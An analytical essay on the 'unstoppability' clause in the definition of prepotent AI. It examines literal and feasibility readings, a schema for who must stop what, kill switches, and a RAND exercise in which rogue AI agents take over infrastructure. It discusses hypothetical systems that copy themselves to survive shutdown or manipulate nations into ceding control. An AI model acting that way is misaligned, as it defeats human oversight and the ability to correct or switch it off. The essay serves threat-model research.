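# Applying the unstoppability test in the definition of prepotent AI

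## What the definition says and what counts as stopping

Prepotent AI is artificial intelligence whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way humans could not stop or reverse. Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced the term in 2020 in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on how technical research might raise or lower the risk that AI leads to human extinction. They wanted a name for these hypothetical systems that did not assume superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. CHAI (2020), the Berkeley research centre where Critch worked, described prepotence as “a property weaker than superintelligence” and likely to appear sooner.

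Any of three capabilities might be enough to make a system prepotent: outperforming the world's best scientists, engineers and firms at research and industry; copying itself and consuming physical resources faster than civilisation could react; or manipulating nations into ceding control of what they own. Critch and Krueger compare the copying case to a virus that destroys a large organism. The virus can do this without being cleverer than its host in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system.

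The definition has two conditions. The first is that the effects of deployment must be at least as significant as humanity's transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The second, the unstoppability clause, requires that “no concurrently existing collective of humans” would be able to “reverse or stop the transformative impact”, “even if every human in the collective were suddenly in unanimous agreement” that the change should end.

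People often shorten the clause to “no feasible coordinated human effort could stop it”, but the original does not contain the word “feasible”. On his web page for *ARCHES*, Critch describes prepotent AI, “roughly speaking”, as transformative AI that is “impossible or very difficult to ‘turn off’ via human-coordinated efforts”, and he refers readers to the report for the precise version. “Very difficult” is a weaker condition than the inability the clause requires, and “turn off” moves attention from the AI's impact to the machine, so each phrase changes which systems count as prepotent.

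The test can be read in two ways. On the literal reading, humans have the sudden agreement that Critch and Krueger suppose, and all that matters is what they are able to do. On the feasibility reading, what matters is what humans could realistically organise and would accept, given their institutions and interests. Climate change shows how much the two readings can differ. Critch and Krueger note that countries follow local economic incentives and keep emitting carbon despite the combined danger. People could stop much of this if they agreed to, but so far they have not.

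### The clause, phrase by phrase

Critch and Krueger define prepotence "relative to humanity", so whether a system is prepotent depends on the people who face it as well as on the system. The same software can be prepotent in one year and not in another. In one of their scenarios, a conflict among humans destroys resources or coordination after a system is already in use, and the system becomes unsurvivable without any change to its code. They define a prepotent deployment event as either a prepotent system going into use or a system already in use becoming prepotent.

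Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a similar relation as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI at time t and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI activity. They acknowledge that neither term has an agreed scale, so nobody can yet compute the gap, and a widening gap does not prove that control has become inadequate. The expression is still a fair warning to evaluators that measuring only the AI system covers just one side of the relation.

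The "collective" may be one company, an alliance of states or everyone alive. The clause covers every such group, so a system is stoppable if even one of them can stop it. "Concurrently existing" means that the group must exist during the same period as the system, which bears on the choice of time window.

The test is whether the group lacks the "ability" to stop the AI. It excludes willingness by supposing that the group's members are "suddenly in unanimous agreement". Whether this supposition also implies that they have knowledge, organisation or persistence is a question about coordination.

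The definition uses the phrase “reverse or stop”, so doing either defeats a claim of unstoppability. A group that halts a transformation midway has stopped it, even if the change up to that point remains. A group that arrives after the change is complete would have to undo it. Critch and Krueger do not specify how complete the undoing must be. On the related question of how civilisation recovers after a collapse, Sienicki and Sienicki sensibly hold that recovery need not recreate today's institutions and technologies, provided that people regain the capacities a viable future requires. A forecaster could adopt a similar standard for reversal, but would have to state it explicitly.

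The clause ends with a rule that “merely altering the nature of the transformative impact” does not count as stopping it. If people could steer a self-expanding machine industry away from farmland and into deserts, they would alter its impact, but the system would still be unstoppable. Critch and Krueger allow for this when they write that, after a prepotent deployment, humanity “might still have some ability to channel or direct the impact”. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a commentary on the report, reproduces both conditions at length but omits this rule. Anyone who learned the definition there could reasonably think that redirecting the transformation counts as stopping it.

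Critch and Krueger leave open where altering ends and stopping begins, but the first condition suggests a workable line. The group has to end an impact on the scale of humanity's own, so a plan stops it if the plan prevents some of the change still to come and the remaining change is too small to meet the first condition. Under this rule, a slowdown counts only if it permanently keeps the remaining change below that size. Replacing one planetary transformation with a gentler one of equal size does not count. The rule is an inference from the structure of the definition, and an evaluator who prefers another should state it before reaching a verdict.

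Critch and Krueger also set no limit on how much harm stopping the AI may do, no deadline and no minimum probability of success. A plan that killed half of humanity, took two centuries or worked one time in a thousand might therefore count as an ability to stop. Elsewhere in their report they hope that humans will keep “safe and legitimate means” of shutting AI systems down, but neither adjective appears in the clause. The lack of a deadline also makes it harder to show that humanity cannot stop an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failure to recover by a given date does not establish permanent loss. An assessor who has evidence only about that date should report only a failure to recover by then.

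### Transformative, prepotent, extinctive, unsurvivable

Transformative AI is the widest category in Critch and Krueger's scheme. They take the term from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of it as AI that brings about a transition “comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution”. Critch and Krueger describe this as roughly their first condition. On its face, their condition is stricter, since it requires AI to match everything humanity has done to the Earth, including both revolutions.

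Carlsmith writes that a transformation of this size is “the result, not the cause”; it is what forecasters are trying to predict. The same applies to prepotence. Test scores may be evidence about prepotence, but nobody can determine it from scores alone, because it concerns what would happen to the world after deployment and what people could then do about it.

In Critch and Krueger's usage, humanity may still be able to stop or reverse a transformative change after it occurs. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) instead treats "practically irreversible change" as the core of what makes any technology transformative, and then grades the change by its breadth and extremity. Under that definition, the transformativeness condition would already contain much of the unstoppability condition. Forecasts of "transformative AI" are therefore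 poor evidence about prepotent AI until it is clear which sense the forecaster meant.

Prepotent AI is transformative AI that humanity cannot stop. The definition does not require it to be harmful. In an interview excerpted in *The Need for Better Terminology*, Critch says of a single powerful system that "you can imagine it looking after you, but not letting you control it". The danger comes from a separate argument, which Critch and Krueger call the Human Fragility Argument. Human bodies need a narrow range of temperature, air, water, radiation and food that machines do not need, so most possible states of the Earth would kill everyone. An unstoppable transformation that nobody had taken care to make safe would probably end in one of those states. Critch and Krueger decline to say how much care would be enough.

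Unsurvivable AI is the narrowest category. Once in use, it would leave the world in a state in which humanity is “unable to survive”. Critch and Krueger use this as their working test of misalignment, so “misaligned prepotent AI” in their report means the same thing as unsurvivable AI. They also hold that any unsurvivable system is prepotent. This follows if “unable” means the same thing in both definitions, because people who could stop the transformation would have a way to survive it. If an evaluator judges survival by what is physically possible and stopping by what is politically realistic, the claim needs a separate argument.

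Critch and Krueger place a category they call extinctive AI between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. An extinctive system leads to human extinction even though people could save themselves at every point along the way, because they never do. Extinctive AI is a kind of prepotent AI, so the transformation it brings about must be unstoppable, but people could still keep that transformation from ending in extinction. Critch and Krueger mention the category and then set it aside.

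In a similar case that matters more for the unstoppability test, humanity could stop a system outright at every point until the last, but never does. On the literal reading, the system is not prepotent, even if everyone dies, because humanity had the ability to stop it throughout. On the feasibility reading, it may well be prepotent if one should have expected the institutions of the day to fail to stop it. The literal reading has the advantage of distinguishing a machine that is too strong for us from a society that could not get itself to act. Critch and Krueger make the same distinction, since they treat coordination failures as causes of dangerous deployments and not as part of the definition of prepotence. An official who has to decide whether to permit a deployment has good reason to prefer the feasibility reading, because the ability to stop a system doesn't protect anyone if nobody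 will use it.

### A schema for the test

Everything that the clause leaves open fits into one sentence:

> A system is unstoppable if collective C, at coordination level K in world W, has no available plan that costs at most B, finishes within T, and stops the system with probability at least p.

A plan is a course of joint action and may combine several measures in sequence. C is the group whose action is under consideration, and K describes how well its members can agree and act together. W is the state of the world, including its institutions and the defensive technology that makes AI easier to find, contain or switch off. B is the greatest harm to people that a plan may cause and still count as available. T is the time window, and p is the success threshold.

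Some invented figures show the schema at work. Suppose exactly three plans exist against a certain system:

- Its operator can cut power to its own machines. This takes a day, harms nobody and has a 20% chance of working, since copies may be running elsewhere.
- A dozen governments can close every large data centre on their territory. This takes a month, costs ten thousand lives through failed services and has a 70% chance.
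- All governments together can shut down the world's electricity grids. This takes two months, costs fifty million lives and has a 95% chance.

Suppose C is all of humanity, K is full agreement and T is one year. If stopping the system requires a 90% chance of success and at most one million deaths, the system is unstoppable, because only the grid shutdown is reliable enough and it would cause more than a million deaths. If the limit is raised to a hundred million deaths, the same system is stoppable. It is also stoppable if the limit stays at one million but the required chance of success falls to 50%, because closing data centres is then reliable enough.

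Let U(C, K, W, B, T, p) be the set of systems that are unstoppable at a given setting. Enlarging C, K, B or T, with everything else fixed, can only shrink U or leave it unchanged. If a system is outside U, some plan stops it with probability at least p, within the cost ceiling B and the time window T. Raising B or T leaves that plan within both limits. If K rises, a group that could already carry out the plan still can. If C grows, the new members can do whatever they would have done as outsiders, so the old plan still works. The system therefore stays outside U in each case.

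Raising the success bar p has the opposite effect. It disqualifies plans, so U can only grow. Changes in the world W can shrink or enlarge U, because better monitoring may add plans and deeper dependence on AI may remove them.

The argument holds only if the other settings stay fixed. A hundred and ninety governments usually agree on less, and more slowly, than three do. An assessor who enlarges the group and also lowers its assumed coordination to reflect this has changed two settings with opposing effects, so the larger group could be either more or less able to stop the AI.

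Because of this ordering, a system that is unstoppable for all of humanity, in perfect agreement and with no cost ceiling or deadline, is unstoppable for every smaller or more constrained group at the same W and p. If a single firm can stop a system at low cost within a week, no larger effort needs examination. The contested cases lie in between. The literal reading sets C and K as high as they go. If Critch and Krueger's silence about cost and time means that no limits apply, this reading yields the smallest set of unstoppable systems for a given W and p. The feasibility reading lowers K and usually B, so at the same W and p it adds systems and never removes any. Critch and Krueger don't specify p either, and p has no natural default. "Ability" might mean any chance at all or something close to certainty, and the two give very different sets.

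### What a plan must stop

The word “stops” in the schema still leaves open what a plan has to stop. There are at least four candidates: a running system, a process spread over many systems and firms, the physical effects of either, and a technology that others can deploy again.

For many purposes, the thing to stop is a running system. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that operators can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, revoke its permissions or shut down its hardware, and that this works in many settings. It works when people recognise the danger in time, the danger is in components they can reach, and interrupting those components does not create a greater hazard. Even then, switching off a component is different from stopping the process it is part of. Several instances may run at once in different organisations and countries, and other software and people may act on their outputs.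 People may then need to control a whole network of models, infrastructure, institutions and human operators.

They say that spreading a process out does not make it uncontrollable, but that someone has to judge the controls against the whole process. They list six factors in the capacity to intervene: locating the process, observing its behaviour, having the authority to act, isolating components, the dependence of important functions on the system, and the availability of independent fallbacks. They offer no formula for combining these. In the schema, locating, observing and isolating mainly affect the probability that a plan works, authority is mainly part of coordination, and dependence and fallbacks mainly determine how much would be lost by carrying out the plan. If the definition is read literally, with no limit on acceptable losses, missing authority and heavy dependence therefore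 mostly stop counting as obstacles, and so do many of the practical reasons for doubting an off switch. A forecaster who cites dependence as evidence of unstoppability is already assuming some limit on those losses.

“Shutdown” is less definite than it sounds. Critch and Krueger consider using it to mean that the system no longer exerts control over its environment, but for an AI system flying an aircraft, that would mean a crash. They prefer the idea of a handoff, in which control passes safely to people or to another system. They also raise the harder question of what it means to shut down a system that has already sent a copy of its source code to another system, but their report doesn't answer it.

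Under the definition, humans must be unable to reverse or stop “the transformative impact of the technology”. This wording favours testing whether people can stop the physical effects, together with any process, copy or successor that would go on producing them. Switching off the original system is one way to do this, but it is sometimes sufficient and sometimes irrelevant. Stopping one of the four candidates does not necessarily stop the others. People might end an epidemic while the model that caused it is still running, or delete the model while the epidemic continues.

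Three cases show how much depends on the choice.

| Case | Running system | Wider process | Physical effects | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model switched off after it has released a pathogen | Stopped | Stopped, unless other systems or people carry on its work | Continue until the outbreak ends | Open to anyone who holds a copy |
| An automated industry with no central system | No single system to switch off | Continues unless enough firms halt together | Continue while the firms operate | Open to new firms |
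| A banned system that a second developer rebuilds | First one stopped, second one running | Interrupted, then resumed | Interrupted, then resumed | Not stopped |

In the pathogen example, an operator finds out what its model has done and switches it off within the hour. Under Critch's loose gloss, the system cannot be prepotent, because somebody has turned it off. The formal clause leaves the question open, because the impact is the spread of infection, which is continuing. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI system need not remain active throughout a cascade, since one action can start failures that continue without it where the surroundings are vulnerable enough. Forecasters should respect their condition that anyone who proposes such a chain must specify the initiating action, how the harm spreads, and which barriers would have to fail. Here the barriers would include quarantine, treatment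 and vaccines. If some group could use these to end the outbreak, it could stop the impact, even though it could not reverse the deaths that had already occurred.

There are two further reasons for caution about calling this model prepotent. First, a pandemic could kill a large share of humanity without transforming the Earth as much as humanity has, which is the first condition. Showing that mass death would lead to extinction takes a separate argument, because human populations are dispersed and some might adapt. Second, the harm may not be attributable to the model. Critch and Krueger leave the risks of hazardous technologies that people might develop with AI's help, including bioweapons, outside their research agenda. That doesn't change the clause, but it suggests that they had a different kind of case in mind. They also leave open what it means for a system to “bring about” a result,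 for example when one system builds another that does the damage. A model that releases a pathogen by its own action fits the clause fairly well. If a person takes the last step, the verdict depends on a causal rule that the evaluator has to supply.

The automated industry is closer to what Critch and Krueger had in mind. They define an AI system as “any collection of one or more automated decision-making units”, and they do not assume that the units cooperate or share a maker, so a whole sector can count as one system. In their scenario, autonomous corporations take over finance, supply chains and manufacturing, then perhaps mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they can sustain and expand an economy with no humans in it. Humanity loses its trade leverage, and this “could constitute prepotence for the collective machine economy”. No particular person or group has deployed that economy,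 so none is responsible for making it safe. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Critch discussed side effects of competition among many AI systems and their stakeholders as the most likely source of existential risk.

If the test is applied to a running system, the automated industry passes as stoppable far too easily, because someone could cut the power to each firm's machines. Applying the test to the process instead means determining whether people could halt enough firms at once and survive the result. Critch and Krueger identify two ways in which local shutdowns can fail in combination. Shutdowns that are safe individually may be dangerous together, just as one hospital doctor can take a sick day but all of them cannot take the same one. And if most units stop while a few continue, the remaining ones may become dangerous, like pilots who take off while the world's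 air traffic controllers are on strike.

Even so, the scenario as they tell it does not quite meet their own definition. Without trade leverage, humans can no longer buy or bargain for a change of course, but they might still be able to cut the cables. To be prepotent on the literal reading, the industry would also have to withstand physical action by people in full agreement, through its scale, its dispersal or its ability to rebuild. The feasibility reading is easier to satisfy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a possible future in which people understand the world largely through networks of AI systems. Those people might never agree that the industry should stop, and a plan that depends on their agreement would then fail for lack of participants, even if they could still cut the cables.

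In the last case, a government bans a system, the developer deletes it, and a year later a second developer builds it again. Critch and Krueger argue that soon after anyone learns to delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, its creators will have an incentive to sell copies and other research groups will have reasons to reproduce what it can do. Because their definition applies to an AI "system or technology", an evaluator may test either one. The first system was stoppable, since its developer deleted it after the ban. But the technology survived, and a successful plan to stop it would have to keep every capable developer from deploying it for as long as anyone knows how.

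That requires deciding what counts as the same technology. A second system with different code and similar abilities might have the same effect on the world. Critch and Krueger suggest, when discussing copies of AI systems, that shared identity may have to be a matter of degree. For the unstoppability test, whether two systems have the same effect is the better guide, because the clause is about impact. If the rebuilt system would transform the world in the same way and to the same extent, the ban has delayed the impact rather than stopped it.

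It also matters whether the system or a human developer does the rebuilding. A system that copies itself to new machines before the shutdown can survive even if every member of the group agrees to stop it, because their agreement does not delete the copies. But if the collective is all of humanity and its agreement lasts, a human developer is part of that agreement and does not rebuild. On the literal reading, human redeployment alone can therefore never make a technology unstoppable. On the feasibility reading it can, depending on whether the second developer belongs to the collective and how firmly its members keep to their agreement.

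## Choosing whose coordination counts

Whether an AI system counts as unstoppable depends on who is trying to stop it (C in the schema) and how well they coordinate (K). The main candidates for C are the developer, a single state, the states that host most of the world's computing power, and all of humanity. For K, an evaluator can assume that the group agrees completely, assume that it coordinates as well as it could with effort, or predict what its present institutions would do. Two forecasters who choose different settings may reach different verdicts even if they agree on all the facts.

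### Which group

The developer can usually act first. It knows the system best, and it can switch off its own servers without help if the model runs only there. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research organisation RAND, considers a local cutoff “probably technically trivial”, since someone only has to unplug a cable (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). If copies are running elsewhere, stopping them may take a larger group, and Vermeer calls stopping or containing a system on a global scale “an almost impossible thing to do”.

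A state can compel the firms on its territory and send police or soldiers to those that refuse, subject to its laws on cutting off their electricity. The state is often the most useful choice for an official deciding whether to license a deployment, because the test then covers what the official's own government could do if things went wrong. But a state has no such power over copies running abroad.

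The states that host most computing power could together shut down most of the machines that a very large system needs, and there are few enough of them to negotiate. But they may be rivals, and they could not stop a system that can run on the remaining machines.

Only a test of humanity as a whole can justify the claim that humanity cannot stop a system, but it is less clear that humanity is a group in the relevant sense. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, holds that a collective needs organisational structure, such as a formal or informal decision procedure, and that classing people together does not give them one. *Understanding Political Feasibility* illustrates this with a vineyard whose grapes will rot unless someone picks them. A fruit-pickers' union can pick them, but a set of people who happen to be nearby, most of them unwilling, cannot, even if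 there are enough of them. *What 'We'?* (2015) argues that it is a mistake to assign obligations to uncoordinated groups.

Firms and states count as agents by this standard, but humanity currently does not, because it has no procedure for deciding what everyone will do. Critch and Krueger avoid this problem by supposing that humans suddenly agree, which gives humanity a shared aim but no way to divide up the work.

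An evaluator has to keep the same group in mind throughout the test. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, warn that "we" can refer to different groups within a single claim about what we ought to do and what is feasible for us. In "we could shut it down, but we would never agree to", the first "we" may refer to a dozen governments and the second to their voters.

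The size of a group often matters less than how many of its members a plan needs. Lawford-Smith's main example is a firm of four furniture movers who have dropped a piano on a child. If lifting it takes all four, one refusal leaves the child trapped. If the firm has eight movers and any four can lift it, half of them can refuse and the others can still free the child. If more than four would get in each other's way, extra helpers hinder the rescue.

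In a large group, a plan that needs every member is much less likely to succeed than one that needs most of them. Suppose 190 governments each have a 99% chance of keeping their part of an agreement, independently of one another. A plan that needs all of them has a 0.99<sup>190</sup> chance of full compliance, or about 15%. A plan that needs any 180 of them is almost certain to get enough. Real defections are not independent, because one government's withdrawal gives others a reason to follow, so the second estimate is too optimistic. Even so, a forecaster who writes “this would require every country” should check whether fewer would be enough.

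### How well the group acts together

Read literally, the test assumes that everyone agrees to stop the system. This distinguishes a system that is too powerful to stop from one that continues only because people disagree. If people could not stop a system even when they all agreed, no treaty or emergency committee will help after deployment, and the only remedy is not to deploy it.

Predicting what present institutions would do has the advantage of tracking the actual danger, since people will face a dangerous system with the governments, rivalries and habits of discussion they have. Critch and Krueger describe several ways in which discussion of extinction risk from AI could break down. For example, repeated false alarms might lead people to dismiss a real warning, or opinions might divide along party lines, as they have on climate change. Such breakdowns would make people less likely to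 stop an AI system, even though they would not make the system more capable.

This setting is problematic because an election can change the verdict. A government could make a system "unstoppable" by resolving never to stop it, which isn't what the word ordinarily means. Someone who hears that verdict may also conclude that resistance is pointless, when the evaluator meant only that nobody was planning to resist.

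The middle setting, coordination that the group could reach with effort, is the right one for deciding what to prepare. Lawford-Smith distinguishes abilities that agents have now from abilities they can acquire by using the ones they have. For example, someone who speaks no Portuguese can learn it by taking a class. Likewise, states with no agreement on AI emergencies may be unable to act together now, but they may be able to sign an agreement and rehearse it.

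As an example of successful coordination, Critch and Krueger cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As examples of coordination failing, they cite the stock-market “flash crash” of 6 May 2010, which came from competing traders' use of algorithms, and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the new weapons. They don't decide which precedents are the better guide. The ozone case shows that states can agree to give up a profitable technology, but it is weak evidence about an emergency that lasts weeks. “With effort” also means little until the evaluator specifies whose effort, how much and starting when.

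An invented example shows how the two choices interact. Suppose copies of a system run in data centres around the world, and the transformation ends if people shut down at least 90% of the computing capacity running them within a month. The developer controls 20% of this capacity, its home state controls 50%, and six host states together control 95%. The table gives the probability that each group succeeds.

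| Group | Agreement granted | After a year of preparation | Institutions as they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Home state | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Six host states | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| All humanity | 99% | 60% | 5% |

If the success threshold is 50%, the six states can stop the system when they are agreed or prepared, but not as they are. Agreement doesn't help the developer or the home state, because they control too few of the machines. Adding the rest of humanity helps only in the first column, because in the other two no institution exists to direct everyone. Disunity accounts for the fall from 95% to 5%, and a year of preparation would remove much of that danger. Such preparation would be useless if the figure in the first column were also 5%.

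### Whether unwillingness is inability

The choice between these settings depends partly on whether people who will not do something are therefore unable to do it. Philosophers have discussed this question at length because critics so often object that a political theory's demands are infeasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* defines a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about.

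Probability alone is a poor measure of feasibility. Brennan and Southwood imagine a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, so his going is feasible, however unlikely. They propose that an action is feasible if someone who tried it would have a reasonable probability of success. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), David Estlund similarly defines people as able to do whatever they would tend to succeed at if they tried and kept trying.

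By this standard, a government that keeps its data centres open because closing them would be expensive is still able to close them. It won't, but Estlund argues that "won't" does not imply "can't". Critch and Krueger's supposition of sudden agreement plays the same role as the condition "if they tried", so the literal reading has respectable philosophical support.

A harder case is someone who cannot bring themselves to try, such as Estlund's example of a person who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon but is too frightened to step onto it. He argues that being unable to muster the will to do something does not entail being unable to do it, and he defends this step against the philosopher David Wiens in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). In *Feasibility* (2016), Zofia Stemplowska tentatively proposes a different test: people are merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive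 would move them, even one that nobody could offer, such as immortality. By this test, a terrified person is unable to cross the bridge if no incentive would get them onto it. She makes an exception for people who refuse because they think the act wrong, since their convictions do not limit what they are able to do.

Her test gives an odd result for AI, because survival is about as strong an incentive as there is, and in the cases that matter it is already present. A government that would close its data centres on learning that its citizens would otherwise die is able to act but currently unwilling. If it has been warned of this and still does nothing, the cost of closing them is a poor explanation. More likely, its leaders do not believe the warning, do not trust other states to act too, or cannot get their own institutions to carry out the order.

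Distrust and disorganisation are problems of groups, and for groups the condition “if they tried” is too generous. Stemplowska imagines everyone on Earth who can touch their nose doing so next Tuesday. If everyone tried, nearly everyone would succeed, so the conditional account makes this highly feasible, more so than scoring a planned goal in football. Yet nobody has a way to get billions of people to try on the same day. Stemplowska accepts that no individual could get everyone to do it and, as a separate claim, that everyone's doing it is infeasible, because the people involved could not know that anyone needed them to do it. A single person can try simply by deciding to, but billions of unorganised people would first need the organisation they lack.

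Estlund's own principle for groups is compatible with this. He says that a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do whatever that would require of them. He does not say that this condition is sufficient.

Lawford-Smith derives a group's ability from the abilities of its members. She considers whether the German military could have overthrown Hitler. It had weapons, training and physical access, but informers were everywhere, the penalty for treason was probably death, and no soldier could tell whom to trust. She concludes that the soldiers could not do their parts, so the military probably lacked the ability. A group of officers attempted a coup in July 1944 and failed. This fits her concession that soldiers could have acted “very recklessly”, which she does not count as a real option.

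If every soldier in that army had suddenly wanted Hitler gone but kept it secret for fear of the others, nothing would have happened. An evaluator who assumes unanimity should therefore say whether the members also know that the others agree. Critch and Krueger's phrase “in unanimous agreement” most naturally implies that they do. If so, the soldiers have no informers among them and no reason to fear one another, and the army that Lawford-Smith judged incapable becomes capable. The literal reading thus describes what a united humanity could do, and should not be reported as what humanity, as now organised, is able to do.

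### Agreement is not knowledge

Even people who agree, and know that they agree, may not know how to stop a system. Suppose there are ten possible plans and exactly one will work, but the evidence doesn't favor any of them and there is time to try only one. Whichever plan people choose has a 10% chance of working.

With a success threshold of 50%, this system is stoppable if a working plan only has to exist, and unstoppable if the group has to be able to identify it. More agreement would not help, because eight billion people who unite behind plan four still have only a 10% chance of success. The group could raise its chance to 50% with an investigation that ruled out eight of the plans, or with enough time to make five attempts, one after another.

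Estlund would not call this an ability. He points out that it is possible to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, but nobody has the ability to do so, because someone who tried would not tend to succeed. The working plan is certainly among the ten, just as the jack is in the deck. Stemplowska explicitly makes knowledge a condition of feasibility. In her example, escape is not feasible for a prisoner who does not know that pressing a certain stone would open a secret passage.

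Her second example distinguishes ignorance about what other people will do from ignorance about the machine. Two people sit in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons, and can save a life only by pressing the same number. If each presses at random, they have a one in 1,000 chance of matching. A telephone would solve their problem, because all they lack is knowledge of each other's choice. It would not help in the ten-plan case, because everyone on the call would lack the same information about the machine. Coordination can overcome that kind of ignorance only if someone in the group already has the answer and the others can recognise it.

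Logicians have made the same distinction precise. In Marc Pauly's coalition logic (2002), the formula [C]φ means that the members of coalition C have a joint action that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. Enlarging a coalition never removes an ability in this logic, just as enlarging C never makes a system harder to stop if everything else is fixed. But the formula does not depend on what the members know. The ten-plan case has ten possible situations, one for each plan that might be right, and "C can stop the system" is true in all of them.

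Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek took up the missing element in *Agents that Know How to Play* (2004). They separate knowing that one has a winning strategy from knowing which strategy wins. Let *w* range over the situations that the group cannot tell apart, and *a* over its joint actions:

- The group knows that it can win: for every *w*, there is some *a* that stops the system.
- The group knows how to win: there is some *a* that stops the system for every *w*.

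In the ten-plan case, only the first condition is true. Real groups are rarely certain, so the second condition needs a probability in place of “every”. In the schema, a plan's chance of success should therefore be conditional on what the group will know when it has to act.

An evaluator could instead assume that the group has perfect knowledge as well as perfect agreement, but then almost no AI would count as unstoppable. For most software, there is probably some sequence of keystrokes that would disable it, and the group would know that sequence. By the same standard, thieves could open nearly any bank account, because some password would work.

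Not everyone in the group needs to know the whole plan. Jamroga and van der Hoek's formal system allows one group to identify a strategy that another carries out, and Stemplowska accepts that participants in a collective action may need to know only that their own part is called for. A small staff could work out a plan for millions to follow, provided the millions can tell which staff to believe. If ten experts each recommend a different plan and one of them is right, the group still cannot use the right plan without knowing whose it is.

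### One government under attack

RAND has tested how officials and analysts reason in such a situation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., October 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Fifty people took part, with between 11 and 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which advises the president.

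In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks occur worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

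The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They considered these responses mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

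The exercise is a close real-world counterpart of the ten-plan case. The players had a common purpose and one president to advise, but this did not settle which of several incompatible plans to follow. Their position was worse in one respect, because a wrong guess could also make another plan harder to carry out. For example, a country that has just mobilised against China will struggle to win China's help a week later.

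The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. In the logicians' terms, these actions help for every *w*, but nobody established that they would be enough to stop the agents.

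The evidence on how well present institutions coordinate is discouraging. In all four runs, players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable machines, which would need the help of the companies that build and run them, some of them abroad. Players in every run also considered cooperation with China and other countries vital against a rogue AI, and wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response, which is the problem in Lawford-Smith's overcrowded piano example on a national scale.

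Many players thought that responding effectively to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. That judgment deserves limited weight because the designers wrote a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere, and the players discussed options without carrying any out. The exercise also covers only one government. It is better evidence of what officials would not know and would have to improvise than of whether a united effort would succeed.

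Vermeer, who co-wrote the RAND report, describes another obstacle in Hall's article, that “the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch”. He says this holds even where building one is trivial, because shutting a system down harms competitiveness and operations. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Berkeley centre where Critch worked, adds that people would have to decide when to use it, perhaps before they have all the facts. That lack of knowledge would remain a problem even if we assumed that everyone agreed. The unwillingness Vermeer describes doesn't matter on the literal reading, but it may decide the case on the feasibility reading, because a forecaster has to expect a company with rivals to delay.

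### An AI that is powerful through persuasion

One of Critch and Krueger's examples of prepotence, a system that manipulates nations into ceding control of what they own, fits badly with their unanimity clause. To show that such manipulation is possible in principle, they note that one man's words, at a time of geopolitical unrest, did much to bring about the Holocaust.

Suppose an AI system controls only the servers it runs on, and gets its way because ministers, executives and voters do what it recommends. If everyone on Earth suddenly agreed that the resulting transformation should stop, the ministers would withdraw their orders, the technicians would cut the power, and the system would be off within the hour. Its influence depends entirely on people's willingness to follow it, and the clause assumes that willingness is gone. On the literal reading, the system was therefore never prepotent,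 even if in reality no one would ever have turned against it.

The example can still fit the definition if people have already given up the means to act. Critch and Krueger write of nations that “cede control of their resources”, and persuasion may be only the first step. Once governments have handed their weapons, power stations and factories to machines that the AI system directs, changing their minds would not be enough to stop it. The system would then become prepotent during its deployment, once people had transferred too much to take back, which Critch and Krueger's definition of a prepotent deployment event allows. People might also lose the means to act without handing anything over. In what Critch and Krueger call human enfeeblement, people grow physically or mentally weaker because AI systems do so much for them, and a population that no longer knows how to run a power grid by hand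 has fewer plans available.

An evaluator who adopts the literal reading should assume that people stay in agreement for the whole time window. The clause says that people are “suddenly” in agreement, which might seem to allow for a skilled manipulator talking them out of it by the next morning. But the clause assumes unanimity in order to set human disunity aside, and an agreement that collapsed overnight would not do that.

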